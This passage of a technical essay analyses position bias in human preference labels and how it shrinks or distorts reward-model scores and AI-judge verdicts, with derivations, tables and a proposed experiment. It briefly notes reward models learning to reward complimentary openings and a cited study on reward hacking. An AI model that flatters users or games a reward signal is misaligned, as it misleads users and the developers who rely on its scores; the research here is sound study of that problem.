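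Because most people are right-handed, this explanation predicts that annotators will choose the right-hand response more often. That would fit the lean towards Response 2 in HelpSteer2 if that response was shown on the right, but not the opposite lean in the code tasks of HelpSteer3. The explanation makes no prediction for Copilot Arena, which shows one suggestion above the other.

Rodway and Schepman, in *A leftward bias for the arrangement of consumer items*, showed people two arrangements of the same pair of goods and found that they preferred the arrangement with the more attractive item on the left. This doesn't contradict Casasanto, since people were judging arrangements and not choosing an item, but it does mean that "people prefer the right" is too general a claim.

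### Easier keys and acceptable answers

Sometimes one option takes less work to choose, as with the single-key shortcut in Copilot Arena. On a labeling page, one button may be closer to the text, or already highlighted so that pressing Enter selects it. This explanation predicts a bias towards the option that is easier to choose, and that the bias will move when the designers move the button.

The mouse pointer stays where the labeler last clicked, so if the page doesn't move, the labeler can repeat the previous choice without moving the mouse. That would produce runs of choices for the same slot but no overall surplus for either slot, since some runs would be for A and others for B.

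Saving half a second matters only to an annotator who hardly cares which response wins. More careful judgement should therefore reduce this bias when the responses differ in quality, and reduce it less when they are equally good.

A labeler can save far more effort by not reading the second response. Choosing the first option that seems good enough is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, who is not the Simon of the Simon effect. It predicts a surplus for whichever response people read first. It also predicts a different pattern across easy and hard pairs from that of the constant b. If a share s of the labels come from people who take the first response unread against the second, then

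P(labeler chooses first) = s + (1 − s)σ(Δ).

The next table compares s = 0.1 with b = 0.2, which give the same result when the responses are equally good.

| Lead of the second response | First response chosen, no bias | With b = 0.2 | With one label in ten from satisficing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

Unlike a constant b, satisficing keeps causing mistakes even when the second response is far better, because some annotators never read it. (The formula ignores the possibility that a terrible first response makes them read the second.) A few pairs with an obvious winner would therefore reveal satisficing. HelpSteer2 offers little support for it, because the surplus was for Response 2, which most annotators presumably read last, and came mainly from mild preferences.

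Time pressure and fatigue should make satisficing worse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people rely more on biased shortcuts when they are short of time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged strain changes what labelers reward, perhaps in the same direction for everyone who works under the same conditions. This hypothesis, which they have not yet tested, is about the content of responses. But if strain also makes people stop reading early, a tired team that reads from left to right would tend to favor the left response.

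In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend varying the order of presentation to check for satisficing. Their data concern a related problem, annotators who have no preference to report. One annotator in a public dataset rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. They say inconsistencies persist even among annotators who pass attention checks.

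Slowing down may help a rushed labeler discover that one response is better, but a labeler who has no preference even after reading carefully must still break the tie somehow, and can always use position to do so.

### The slower response in SEAL Showdown

SEAL Showdown is a public ranking of chatbots run by the data company Scale AI. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two responses side by side, one from the model they are using and one from another model. Both responses appear as the models generate them. The user then chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

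Scale AI ranked the models using a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for differences in length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred longer and more richly formatted responses. They also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Adjusting for loading time moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. The ordinary version fell only from second to fourth.

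Scale AI suggests that users unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, even though they don't enjoy waiting. A pull towards the side that changed last would also make users prefer the slower response, because its text is the last to stop growing.

The two accounts differ on whether the length of the delay matters. If users take a delay as a sign of thought, they should favor the slower response more when it loads twenty seconds later than when it loads one second later. If users are primed to choose whichever side changed last, the length of the gap shouldn't matter. Scale AI's analysis can't distinguish the two accounts, because the coefficient on the difference in loading time could be positive under either.

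Priming also requires the user to choose within about half a second of the last word. That seems unlikely for a typical user, who still has to read the end of the slower response. On timing alone, Scale AI's explanation is more plausible than priming.

Several other explanations could account for the preference for slower responses. A user who starts with the response that loads first will finish with the slower one, so recency would favour it. Moving text attracts the eye, so users may also look last at the slower response. The slower response may also be better. The regression gives each chatbot its own strength score, so the loading-time term draws on comparisons in which a response was unusually slow for that chatbot. A chatbot that spends longer than usual on a hard question may give a better answer as a result. Scale AI warns that its regression may omit factors that explain the correlation.

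The rankings also suggest that delay alone does little to make users prefer a response. Before adjustment for style, the thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each shared a rank with the ordinary version, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4 ranked two places below its ordinary version. If users strongly preferred slower responses, the thinking versions should have ranked higher, unless thinking also changed the text in ways that users disliked.

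To separate the effect of delay from that of movement, an experiment could show users two finished responses at the same moment, each with a randomly assigned note of how long it took to write. If users take delay as a sign of thought, they should prefer the response with the longer stated time. If they are instead drawn to the side that changed last, the stated time should not affect their choice, since both responses appear at once.

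### An experiment that would decide

In an ordinary interface, side, reading order and key placement go together. The experiment has to vary each of them independently, along with the order in which the responses appear and the time allowed. One trial could run as follows:

1. The software picks a pair that earlier labelers, seeing it in both orders, split about evenly. It puts one response on the left and the other on the right at random.
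2. The labeler reads the responses one at a time, each in its own place. The software decides at random whether the left or the right one comes first.
3. Both texts disappear, then return two seconds apart, again in random order. Any activation from the first return has faded by the time of the second.
4. One text has a blue frame and the other an orange one. A left key and a right key light up in the same two colours, and the labeler presses the key that matches the better response. The colours of the keys and frames vary at random.
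5. On half the trials, the labeler has to answer within a second of the second text's return. On the other half, the keys start working only after twenty seconds, and the labeler can reread both texts.

There is no tie button. For one response in each pair, call it X, the analysis would fit

P(labeler chooses X) = σ(Δ + b₁·side + b₂·read + b₃·key + b₄·last + b₅·match).

Each variable is +1 or −1. *Side* is +1 if X is on the right, *read* is +1 if the labeler read X last, *key* is +1 if X's key is on the right, and *last* is +1 if X returned last. *Match* is +1 if X's key is on the side where the last text returned. Because the software sets side, reading order, keys and order of return independently, the five variables are uncorrelated, and every trial helps to estimate all five effects. Fitting the quick and slow trials separately shows how each effect differs between them.

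| Explanation | Response it favours | Where it shows up | With more time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | The one read last | *Read*, positive | Weaker if labelers reread |
| Primacy | The one read first | *Read*, negative | Weaker if labelers reread |
| Satisficing | The one read first, even if clearly worse | *Read*, negative | Much weaker |
| Gaze | The one looked at longest or last | *Side*, *read* or *last*, depending on where people look | Weaker if looking evens out |
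| Dominant hand | The one on the labeler's dominant side | *Side*, with opposite signs for right- and left-handers | Little change in ties |
| Easier key | The one whose key takes less effort | *Key* | Little change in ties |
| Simon effect | The one whose key is on the side that changed last | *Match*, positive | Gone |
| Delay read as thought | The one that seems to have taken longer | Only in the experiment with stated times | Little change |

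*Last* and *match* distinguish the effect of attention from that of a primed key. Attention makes people more likely to choose the text that has just returned, whichever key selects it, while a primed key does so only when that text's key is on the same side as the text.

The experiment should also recruit about as many left-handers as right-handers, since an ordinary sample contains too few left-handers to test whether the bias reverses for them. An eye-tracker would show whether an effect of side or order disappears once the analysis accounts for looking time. Some pairs should have an obvious winner, to catch labelers who never read the second response.

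The coloured keys are the least natural part of the experiment, and they will cause labelers to sometimes select the response they didn't prefer. These slips don't favour either side, but they pull every estimate towards zero. A second group should therefore use ordinary buttons under the texts, to measure how large the combined bias is in practice.

### How many labels it would take

Small biases need large samples. Suppose n independent labels come from equally good pairs, and the question is whether people choose one slot more than half the time. The share of choices for that slot has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. By the usual 5% standard, the share counts as different from 50% if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. If δ is the distance of the true share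 from one half, then δ = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives

n ≈ 1.96/δ².

(The 1.96 here is 1.4 squared. Its resemblance to the other 1.96 is an accident.)

| True share for one slot | Comparable finding | Independent labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50.7% | Controlled first look | About 40,000 |
| 51% | | About 19,600 |
| 53.3% | Response 2 in HelpSteer2 | About 1,800 |
| 54.1% | Controlled viewing time | About 1,200 |

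Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many labels. Testing whether a bias weakens when people take longer to choose also takes many labels, because it means comparing two halves of the data. If one slot got 53.3% of the choices on quick trials and 50% on slow ones, detecting the difference would take about 7,200 labels.

These numbers assume that each label is independent of the others, as it would be if every label came from a different person. Labels from one person are not independent, because that person's habits influence all of them. The hundredth label from someone who always favours the left says a little more about that person and almost nothing about people in general. If each person gives m labels, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

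1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the share of left choices varies from person to person with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. Then ρ is 0.07²/0.25, or about 0.02. About 60% of SEAL Showdown's users took part in three or fewer comparisons, and with three labels per person the experiment needs about 1,870 labels instead of 1,800. A paid annotator may label hundreds of comparisons. At 300 labels per person, the experiment needs about 12,600 labels, which would come from only 42 people.

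Collecting more labels from each person can't make up for having too few people. If labelers' habits varied by the same amount, detecting a bias of one percentage point would take at least about 380 labelers, however many comparisons each one made.

Randomising within each person helps with *last* and *match*. If the last text to return is on the left in half of a person's trials and on the right in the other half, a constant habit of favouring the left cancels out of both. The remaining variation is in how strongly people respond to the return itself, and it may be smaller. Randomising doesn't help with *side* or *key*, because there the habit is what the experiment is meant to measure.

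Different people's labels can be correlated too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions would reduce the effective number of independent labels. If everyone on a team works under the same deadline, hiring more people for it adds less information than the formula for separate individuals implies. The labels should therefore come from several teams with different schedules.

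## What position bias does to a reward model that scores one response at a time

How much position bias harms a reward model depends more on how the developers placed the responses than on what causes the bias. If every kind of response appears equally often on each side, the model should still rank responses correctly, but its scores will be too close together. If one kind of response usually appears on the favoured side, the model learns part of the position effect as quality and scores those responses too high. Most of this argument is algebra, because no published study seems to have trained reward models on human labels with a known position bias.

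### Why the model cannot learn to prefer the left

A scalar reward model scores each response separately and has no input for whether the response was shown on the left or the right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a small final layer computes the score from the language model's internal state at the last token.

A reward model that scores one response at a time gives two responses with equal scores a 50% chance each of being preferred, whichever comes first. To represent a preference for the left, the model would have to add a constant b only to the score of the response on the left. Adding b to every score would not change the predictions, because the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

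A reward model that scores one response at a time doesn't see whether the response was shown on the left or the right, so it can fit the labels only from the text. Position bias then acts as a kind of noise in the labels, unless the text is related to the position. In that case, the model can use features of the text as a proxy for position.

### Balanced slots

Suppose response X is better than response Y by Δ, and X comes first in half of the comparisons. Labelers choose X with probability σ(Δ + b) when it comes first and σ(Δ − b) when it comes second. Without a record of the slot, the reward model is fitted to the average:

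m(Δ) = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

When Δ is zero, the two terms are σ(b) and σ(−b), which add up to 1, so m is one half. Both terms rise with Δ, so the better response wins more than half the time, however large b is.

Position bias does change how quickly m rises. Near Δ = 0, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ). For an unbiased labeler, this is ¼ at Δ = 0.
2. For a biased labeler, both terms have the slope σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) at Δ = 0, and so does their average.
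3. The net slot preference D is 2σ(b) − 1, so σ(b) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(b) = (1 − D)/2. Their product is ¼(1 − D²).

Between responses of similar quality, the fitted gap is therefore 1 − D² times the true one. (D also equals tanh(b/2), the form in which some papers give it.)

The gaps shrink by a fraction D², so a small bias has little effect. If labelers split 53.3% to 46.7% between equally good responses, as they did over all pairs in HelpSteer2, D is 0.066 and the gaps shrink by about 0.4%. With Copilot Arena's split of 82% to 18%, D is 0.64 and the gaps shrink by about 41%.

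Larger gaps lose a smaller share. Cai and colleagues give an exact expression:

m(Δ) − ½ = (σ(Δ) − ½) · (1 − D²) / (1 − D²u²), where u = tanh(Δ/2).

The whole factor is about 1 − D² for close pairs, where u is near 0, and about 1 for very unequal pairs, where u is near 1. The table shows m converted back to log-odds, which is the gap a reward model would learn from one pair with unlimited labels.

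| True gap (Δ) | Fitted gap, 53.3% split | Fitted gap, 82% split | Share kept, 82% split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.993 | 1.35 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.992 | 2.22 | 74% |

The best test of the factor 1 − D² comes from AI judges. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured each judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly its choices responded to differences in quality. They estimated position effects and quality scores on 594 prompts, then fitted the sensitivities on 198 other prompts, once with the position effect and once without it. Leaving it out lowered the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges for which they could compute a ratio between the two fits. The drops followed 1 − D² closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and observed ratios on a log scale.

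The derivation assumes only that choices follow the logistic formula and that b is constant, so it applies to people as well as AI judges. For people, the second assumption is less likely to hold than the first, because b can vary between labelers on a team, whereas an AI judge is a single system.

### Why the overall split understates the loss

The D in the formula is the lean between *equally good* responses. A published split averages over all pairs, including those with a clear winner, where position hardly matters, so it understates D. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 judged three pairs of chatbots, and its position bias was more noticeable when the chatbots performed about equally and could almost disappear when they were far apart. For HelpSteer2, allowing for quality differences at 70% agreement raised the size of b from 0.13 to 0.22, which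 makes D 0.11 and the loss 1.2% instead of 0.4%.

Differences between labelers matter more. If each labeler has their own lean, the slope near Δ = 0 shrinks by the average of their D² values rather than the square of the average D. If half a team leans left with a D of 0.3 and the other half leans right by the same amount, the leans cancel in the overall count, but the gaps still shrink by 9%.

In the extreme case, a few people always pick the first response and the majority judge fairly. Those few people have a D of 1, so the loss equals their share of the labels.

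| Split between equally good responses | Loss if everyone leans equally | Loss if a few always pick one slot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53.3% to 46.7% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| 82% to 18% | 41% | 64% |

The same split can therefore cause a loss fifteen times as large in one team as in another. Estimating the loss requires knowing who gave each label and which slot they chose.

### What smaller gaps do in training

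When developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, they also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, which protects abilities it already has. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective:

average reward − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

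(starting probability) · e^(r/λ).

This optimum depends only on the ratio r/λ, so shrinking every reward by 41% has the same effect on it as multiplying the penalty by about 1.7. Suppose λ is 0.5, the starting model is equally likely to give X or Y, and X's reward is 1 higher than Y's. Training should raise the share of X to 88%. With the 82% split, the fitted difference is 0.62, so training raises the share of X to only 77%.

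Smaller rewards can also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the rewards have low variance across the responses the language model is likely to give, even if the reward model ranks them all correctly. Variance shrinks with the square of the rewards' scale, so rewards at 59% of their proper size have only about 35% of the variance.

Both problems are easy to fix if the shrinkage is uniform. Developers can lower λ, and Razin and colleagues note that many already normalise rewards to a common scale. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses needs no correction, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

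*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some idea of how much shrinkage a training method can tolerate. The researchers simulated labelers in a small grid world and divided every quality gap by a "temperature". A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, so labelers who got a pair right 90% of the time would get it right 75% of the time. Their method did no worse at a temperature of 1.1, which shrinks the gaps by about 9%, but it did worse at 2. A shrinkage of 0.4% is far below the 9% that made no difference there, and a shrinkage of 41%, equivalent to a temperature of 1.7, is close to the 50% that did.

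### When the shrinkage is uneven

Normalising can't restore the right proportions between rewards. Suppose a friendlier tone is worth 0.5 and a correct answer is worth 3, six times as much. With the 82% split, a reward model trained on labels from separate comparisons would learn gaps of 0.30 and 2.22, a ratio of 7.4, so it would undervalue tone relative to correctness.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with one another. If X's true score is 1 above Y's and Y's is 1 above Z's, the labels imply gaps of 0.62 between X and Y, 0.62 between Y and Z, and 1.35 between X and Z. No three scores can produce all three gaps, because the first two sum to 1.24. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any set of true scores once labelers have compared three items with one another. If all three comparisons are equally common, training produces gaps of about 0.65, 0.65 and 1.31.

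The fitted scores then depend on which pairs the labelers happened to compare. Suppose P and Q are both better than R by 3 log-odds units. Labelers compare P directly with R, but they compare Q only with a response halfway between Q and R, which they also compare with R. P gets a lead of 2.22 over R, while Q gets two leads of 0.97, which add up to 1.93 before rounding. Even if Q were better than P by 0.3, it would still score slightly lower. So balanced slots preserve the winner of each pair, but when b is large, the model can misrank responses that labelers never compared directly. With the 53.3% split, the scores of equally good P and Q would differ by less than 0.01.

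The bias may also vary by topic. If labelers rely more on position when comparing long programs than short chat replies, the rewards for code shrink more. Training will then push the language model less strongly towards better code, and rescaling all the rewards by the same factor will not correct this.

### When one kind of response keeps the favoured slot

Suppose the developers are testing a new model, and the interface always puts its response in the favoured slot. Labelers choose that response with probability σ(Δ + b), where b is now positive. The best-fitting scalar reward model therefore scores it Δ + b above the other response, instead of Δ. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the position effect.

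Chatbot rankings usually express such leads in Elo points, a scale from chess on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. One log-odds unit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The 53.3% split gives the new model an undeserved lead of 23 points, and the 82% split gives it 263. For comparison, 19 points separated first from second place on Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025, assuming its points use the same scale.

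If the new model has the favoured slot in only a share q of comparisons, and the responses are equally good, its undeserved lead is

ln[(1 + (2q − 1)D) / (1 − (2q − 1)D)],

which is close to (2q − 1)b when b is small.

| Share of comparisons in the favoured slot | Undeserved Elo, 53.3% split | Undeserved Elo, 82% split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 2 | 22 |
| 70% | 9 | 91 |
| 100% | 23 | 263 |

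With a bias as large as Copilot Arena's, a 55:45 imbalance does about as much harm as a complete imbalance does with the smaller bias.

A reward model's input doesn't include which chatbot wrote a response, so the model can only tie the extra reward to features of the text. If the new model often opens with a compliment to the user, the reward model will score complimentary openings higher, and the language model will then learn to use them. With λ at 0.5, an undeserved reward of 0.13 multiplies the odds of a complimentary opening by 1.3, and an undeserved reward of 1.5 multiplies them by about 21.

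Length may also correlate with position. If an interface puts whichever reply finishes first in the first slot, shorter replies will tend to appear there, and a preference for the first slot will look like a preference for brevity.

Imbalance can also distort the scale. Liu and colleagues give an example with b = 1 where the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. A model fitted without a position term estimates the judge's sensitivity as 0.528 instead of 1. With balanced slots, the estimate would be about 0.79. If the better response came first more than half the time, the imbalance would instead make the gaps look larger.

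### One constant does not fit Copilot Arena

All these formulas treat b as the same for every pair, but the estimates of b for two models in Copilot Arena were 1.53 and 1.83. The mismatch is easier to see in the gap between the models, which should be the same in both positions if b is constant, but differs in Arena's figures.

| Position | Claude 3.5 Sonnet chosen | Gemini Flash chosen | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo |
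| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 86.7% | 85.0% | 0.14 | 24 |
| Bottom | 23.4% | 12.8% | 0.73 | 127 |

The gap at the bottom is five times the gap at the top, so one constant doesn't fit both. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If the roughly 10,000 votes were spread evenly over the nine models, each model had about 1,100 votes in each position, and the difference between the two gaps, 0.59, would be about 3.5 standard errors.

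That calculation treats the votes as independent, but they came from only 833 users. Arena also presented these two models as a surprising case, and the most surprising case among nine models tends to exaggerate the typical difference. The percentages are averages over opponents, not head-to-head results. They also leave out cases where a user rejected both suggestions, which may happen more often with some models than others.

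Voting times support the earlier suggestion that many users accept the top suggestion without considering the other. Chi and colleagues report a median of 6 seconds for votes for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for votes for the bottom one. Votes for the bottom suggestion took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, as expected if users were comparing them, but votes for the top suggestion showed no such trend. If many users do accept the top suggestion without comparing, the loss in Copilot Arena is closer to the 64% for people who always pick one slot than to the 41% for a shared lean.

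### How many wrong labels halve the reward signal

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured what happens to a scalar reward model as its labels get worse. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data and tested them on 8,552 more. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test pairs unchanged.

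The main outcome was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. In curves fitted to the results, the halfway point for DeBERTa was 16.3% of labels swapped, and for Gemma it was 32.6%.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and DeBERTa's stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly small drop on a standard test of reward models, from an average score of 0.804 to 0.757 as the share of random labels rose from 25% to 50%. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of scale. The corrupted models' scores also depended more on length in Wu's experiment, where the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

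Random label swaps are equivalent to one kind of position bias. When the order is random, someone who always picks the first response is in effect tossing a coin, so on pairs with a clear winner, half of their labels are the opposite of a fair judge's. DeBERTa's margin would halve if about a third of all labels came from such people, and Gemma's would halve if about two thirds did. The simple model of Copilot Arena's votes implied that 63% to 72% come from users who accept the top suggestion regardless. If so, labels like these could halve the margin even for Gemma, the larger model. A split like HelpSteer2's is equivalent to swapping 3.3% of labels, well below the lowest level that Wu tested.

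A position bias that all labelers share does less damage than random label swaps, because labelers still respond to quality. If 10% of labels are swapped, even a perfect response wins at most 90% of the time, so no quality gap can look larger than 2.2 log-odds units. A constant bias b doesn't impose this limit. If the better response appears equally often on each side, b also favors it in half of the comparisons and works against it in the other half, so the effects nearly cancel.

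Shared bias does concentrate on close pairs, but another of Wu's tests doesn't show that this is especially harmful. Wu reversed every label in either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. But reversing every close pair teaches the model to rank those pairs backwards, and balanced position bias doesn't do that because it never makes the worse response win most of the time.

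*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a milder and more realistic version, in which close pairs are more likely, but not certain, to be flipped. Its methods still performed well under this noise, although they train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Wu also checked whether damaged rewards lead to worse choices. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The corrupted reward models picked the best response from samples of various sizes, and the clean reward model graded the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

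### Corrections

Randomizing the order of each pair prevents any kind of response from consistently getting the favoured slot, and it takes almost no effort. Some imbalance remains in small samples. In 100 comparisons, a model can easily appear in one slot 55 times, which produces a difference of 22 Elo points under the 82% split. Counterbalancing removes this imbalance too, but neither method removes the shrinkage.

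**A record of the slot.** With one extra field in the dataset, developers can add a position term to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + b·o).

Here o is +1 if the chosen response was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. The developers fit b along with the rewards during training and discard b afterwards.

Recording the slot also reduces the number of labels needed. With the 82% split, measuring a small quality gap with the same precision as unbiased labels takes about 2.9 times as many labels if the slot isn't recorded, but only 1.7 times as many if it is recorded and b is known.

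**Swapped duplicates.** Developers can show some pairs in both orders, preferably to different people. As before, let F be the share of pairs in which the first slot wins both times, and S the share in which the second slot does. If b is constant and the two judgements are independent, quality cancels out of the ratio between them:

F/S = e^(2b), so b = ½ ln(F/S).

Clear winners dilute the overall split but not this estimate. The leaning judge in the earlier example, with an F of 20% and an S of 5%, has a b of 0.69 and a D of one third, although the surplus is only 15 points. Liu and colleagues also use matched swaps to estimate their judges' position effects.

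Among the remaining pairs, in which the same response wins in both orders, the odds that the winner is X are e^(2Δ), which do not depend on b. A reward model trained only on these pairs would learn gaps twice the true size, which is easy to correct. But each pair requires two labels, and the developers have to discard every pair on which the two judgements disagree.

Keeping all the duplicates and averaging the results from both orders gives m(Δ) again, with the same shrinkage. With a true gap of 1 and the 82% split, labelers choose the better response 92.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.4% when it comes second. The average is 65%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.62.

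Averaging the log-odds from the two orders would give the right answer, because (Δ + b) and (Δ − b) average to Δ. A single human label has no log-odds, so estimating them requires either many labels for each order or a regression. In Liu and colleagues' data, averaging the two orders left the AI judges Llama-4-Scout and gemma-3n-E4B at 54% and 71% of their position-adjusted sensitivity, respectively.

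Chatbot rankings can also include Davidson and Beaver's order term to estimate position bias. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes Chatbot Arena's regression, which records which model was on the left and has extra terms for length and formatting. A position term would be simpler than these because it takes the same value in every comparison. LMSYS cautions that length may correlate with real quality, so its length term could absorb some of that quality. A position term avoids this problem if the left-right order is random.

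OSCAR fits a separate position term for each AI judge, along with terms for length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. On four datasets, adding the position term alone reduced prediction error on new prompts by 14% to 23%. On one of them, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

Cai and colleagues tested *DIAL*, which also has a term for each judge, on data in which only 5% of comparisons appeared in the reverse order. Rankings from models that ignored order became much less accurate, while rankings from models with a position term stayed stable.

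Scale AI applies the idea to human preferences. SEAL Showdown's regression includes a fixed intercept, which can absorb a general preference for the left or right, and a term for the model the user was already talking to. Copilot Arena's published ranking has no position term, although Chi and colleagues log which model was on top. In their later data, users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. If every user had that same preference, the ranking would show only about half of the true gap between closely matched models.

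For a team of human labelers, the model would ideally have a separate bias term for each person, because a single intercept can't show left and right leans that cancel out across the team. Many labelers give too few labels to estimate their individual bias reliably, so a practical model would pull each person's estimate towards the team's average.

If the new model always had the favoured slot, adding a position term can't separate quality from position, because the labels determine only their sum, Δ + b. Cai and colleagues show that the two can be separated if the order varies enough, even when no pair appears in both orders. For example, if A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A, adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves 3b.

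## Reward models and AI judges that read both responses in order

A pairwise reward model reads the prompt and both responses in one input, so unlike a scalar reward model, it can learn to prefer one slot. The same is true of AI judges, which are language models that developers prompt to pick the better of two responses, often without training them for the task. Many AI judges favour one slot, some heavily, but this doesn't show that they learned this preference from people.

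### What a pairwise model reads

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) describes a judge as a model that takes a prompt and two answers, A and B, and outputs a probability for each verdict.

NVIDIA researchers trained pairwise models on the HelpSteer2 labels. The input is the prompt, Response 1, Response 2, and a question asking which is better, in that order. The model learned to write out an annotator's reasons and end with a sentence naming the better response. A simpler version learned to give only the verdict.

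Generative reward models write their judgement as text, and not all of them compare pairs. Wang and colleagues' work on HelpSteer3 describes generative models that write a critique of a response and then score it. A model that does this for one response at a time can't have a position bias. Their best generative models were somewhat more accurate than their scalar ones (84.2% against 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark), but a single judgement took over 100 times as much computation. Averaging 32 runs raised accuracy to 85.5%. Averaging reduces random variation, but it wouldn't remove position bias from a model that read a pair in the same order on every run.

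### Why random slots don't prevent it

Suppose people choose the first response with probability σ(Δ + b), and the developers assigned the slots at random. People still choose the favoured slot more often, and a pairwise model's input shows which response was in that slot. The prediction that best fits the labels is therefore σ(Δ + b), which includes the position effect b.

The larger the bias in the labels, the more strongly training pushes the model towards b. On equally good pairs, a model that gives each slot a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.693. If the labels split 53.3% to 46.7%, as in HelpSteer2, learning the split lowers the loss only to 0.691. If they split 82% to 18%, as in Copilot Arena, it lowers the loss to 0.471.

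A model that reads both responses in order can learn the labelers' preference for a slot only if its training inputs keep the order the labelers saw. Many datasets don't record that order, so developers who build pairwise inputs from them have to choose one. If they choose it at random, the model can't learn the preference. The labels still contain the errors that position caused, so the model learns smaller quality gaps between responses, as a scalar model does.

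### Order consistency and flipped copies

A model is order-consistent if swapping the responses swaps its probabilities: a 70% chance for X when X comes first should remain a 70% chance for X when it comes second. Scalar reward models meet this requirement automatically. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry structure guarantees it, because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. (They use "order consistency" for something else, agreement with the true ranking.)

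A pairwise model has to learn to choose the same response regardless of order, or have this consistency imposed. One method is to add a flipped copy of every training example, with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. The preferred response then appears in each position exactly half the time, so favoring one position no longer lowers the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories. In the Chat-Hard category, models have to tell a good response from a great one.

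| Pairwise model | Overall score | Chat-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full version | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Without flipped copies | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| With one written justification per task, not up to three | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Without the detailed reasons | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The rows are not cumulative. The paper compares the model without flipped copies with the full version, so flipping added 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues think it helped by reducing position bias. That is plausible, since the whole gain came from Chat-Hard and safety, and position matters most in close comparisons like those in Chat-Hard. But extra justifications, which have nothing to do with position, raised the Chat-Hard score even more. Flipping also doubles the number of training examples, which alone may have helped. The paper reports accuracy but not how often each model chose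 each slot, so it doesn't show how large the slot preference was with or without flipping. All these models scored below the scalar ones trained on the same data, which scored 91.5 to 94.1.

Developers can also score each pair in both orders. A pairwise model gives a probability for each order, unlike a single human label, so averaging a response's log-odds over the two orders cancels the position bias b.

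This can give a better answer than flipping the training data. A model trained with flipped copies fits the average over both orders, so its quality gaps shrink as a scalar model's do. If a model trained without them has accurately learned the separate effects of quality and position, the developers can remove the position effect afterwards. For a bias the size of HelpSteer2's, the difference between the methods is negligible, and flipping takes less compute because the model reads each pair only once.

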